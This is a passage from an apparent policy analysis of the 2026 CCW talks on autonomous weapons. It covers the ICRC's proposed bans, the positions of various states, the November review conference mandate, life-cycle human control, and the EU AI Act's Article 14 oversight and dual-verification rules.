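The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants a treaty with limits that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

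The Ukrainian video of a soldier with raised hands supports the concern about surrender. A machine would encounter the same ambiguity as the pilot did, and there might be no human available to resolve it.

The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, some objects are lawful targets only for a time. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers, which may be a lawful target during that journey and a civilian vehicle again by the time the weapon arrives.

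This limit would make it safer to approve a class of targets in advance, and it addresses the kind of mistake that destroyed the school in Minab, where a building's use had changed. It would not stop a weapon from mistaking a bulldozer for a tank. It would also be a considerable military disadvantage, since an army could not use these weapons against supply trucks or infantry. Earlier drafts included the limit, but the chair had removed it by July.

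Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants binding rules. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. Its *Box IV* (2026) calls for states to be legally obliged to carry out measures such as testing and training. Austria's argument for a treaty is more practical. Austria expects that letting each state interpret human control for itself would produce a mass of national approaches, which could undermine the law.

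Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. It considers human control important, but would let each state choose its form. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

The United States likewise prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and it sought flexibility on human judgement even in the non-binding report, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its delegates said that any statement of the law had to be accurate, because states belong to different treaties. They also cited the speed of technical change and suggested that governments share how they apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges could be useful even without a treaty, though states have little reason to disclose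 embarrassing failures.

Turkey raised similar objections more explicitly. It insisted that the report creates no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It also held that control and human judgement do not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Few people would dispute this for a missile-defence system. The disagreement is about weapons that could have been given a communications link, a camera or a narrower target list but were not.

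The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which neither Turkey nor the United States has joined, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. What is feasible depends partly on the equipment. A crew with no link to its weapon cannot learn after launch that the target is not military, and could not cancel the attack anyway. The protocol may therefore demand less of a crew with a less controllable weapon, unless some other rule restricts which weapons armies can use. The bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks do this to some extent, but they do not require a link, a recorder or a second source of evidence.

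### The November conference

Support for a treaty grew during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties as ready to negotiate from the chair's text. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 70, or about 55 percent. But decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

The parties met for their review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

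The compromise gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

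Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the group could only formulate elements. But the states that rejected "negotiate" could also block a binding text in 2028. The most useful work before then may be on the clauses that were dropped in September, since France and the United States said that some of the missing topics needed more time.

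### Judgement before the last operator

Some researchers look for human control mainly in the decisions people make before an operator is involved. Wood, who argues for advance limits, is one of them. Horowitz and Scharre also count design, testing and training as a component of control. A report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which its co-author Netta Goussac helped present in Geneva in March, concentrates on procurement. According to the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page for the talks, this is because a government buying a weapon specifies how people will interact with it, reviews its legality and decides what assurance it needs.

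The Patriot and Vincennes cases support this view, because the missing communications link and the missing altitude indicator could have been fixed only before the crews had to decide.

But early decisions rest on forecasts. An engineer who sets a recognition threshold does not know who will be standing near the target five years later. Holland Michel's objection to the idea that an engineer exercises control by writing code years earlier applies here too. Spreading judgement over many people can also lead each to assume that another has checked, as seems to have happened with the target record at Minab.

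The two positions partly overlap. The December draft required human judgement and control across a weapon's life cycle as well as in its use, and Stop Killer Robots wants the life-cycle measures to be binding. The positions differ over whether good design can replace an operator who can intervene. Even if it can, designers need confirmed results more than operators do, because designers are far from the battlefield and may otherwise learn about errors only from tests.

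### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Researchers and campaigners at the September talks held an event on what the EU AI Act might contribute to the debate on human control. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 sets duties for high-risk civilian systems, such as some that police use to identify people. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but has delayed them to December 2027 for systems of this type.

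Providers of such systems must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and safely halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which it calls automation bias.

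Awareness that an aid might fail is a weak protection. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, warning people of this helped far less than letting them see the aid fail during training. A stronger rule would require overseers to practice with each type of failure and be tested on whether they catch it.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, for example when software matches a face on a security camera to a name in a database. Nobody may act on such a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where it would be disproportionate. This exception is large because these are some of the main uses of the technology.

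The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the evidence. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4 percent. But suppose half of each reviewer's mistakes come from pictures that would mislead anyone. Those pictures make up 10 percent of all false matches, and both reviewers confirm all of them. On the remaining matches, each reviewer is wrong about one time in nine, so if those mistakes are independent, both are wrong about one time in 81. In total, both reviewers confirm about 11 percent of the false matches.

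Having reviewers check separately therefore helps catch careless mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a misleading picture. To catch those, one reviewer would need different evidence, such as a record of where the identified person was at the time, which Article 14 does not require.

### The texts against the four checks

The table applies the four checks from the Harpy example to each text. It lists the December draft and the adopted Geneva report separately because the wording changed between them.

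| Text | Authorisation | Intervention | Kill confirmation | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | "Appropriate" human judgment; senior review of many weapons | Weapon ends the attack or asks the operator if it cannot keep to its limits | No duty | Clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | A person assesses legality; limits on targets, time and area | A person must be involved in significant changes to the mission | Investigation of incidents that may have broken the law | By order, by a built-in mechanism, or both |
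| Geneva report, September 2026 | Control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law | Rule on changes to the mission gone, according to France | No duty reported | No reported deletion |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people verify certain biometric matches | Overseer can disregard or reverse the output | No equivalent duty | Stop button or similar |

The texts concentrate on the period before an attack, perhaps because international humanitarian law judges commanders by what they knew then. The closest they come to a check on results is the December draft's requirement that states maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations of international humanitarian law. But somebody must first notice that an incident may have occurred. After the strikes on supposed junior militants in Gaza, officers reportedly learned only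 whether the building had blown up, which would rarely have given them a reason to open an investigation. An internal investigation can also rely entirely on the weapon's own data.

France listed the practical side of accountability among the subjects the adopted report leaves for later, so even this duty may have weakened.

The AI Act imposes further duties outside Article 14. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their products perform throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the system's logs must record who verified each match. An investigator could use these logs to find out who approved a false match, though not necessarily how long they looked at it. These duties would reveal some errors, but they do not require evidence from outside the system.

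The US directive is mainly about design and approval. It does not cover the results of strikes, but American forces have separate procedures for battle damage assessment. Even so, a weapon could pass both senior reviews without any plan for confirming what it hits. Harpy shows that confirmation has to be planned before launch, because a crew can hardly arrange a second drone or a satellite image once the strike is over.
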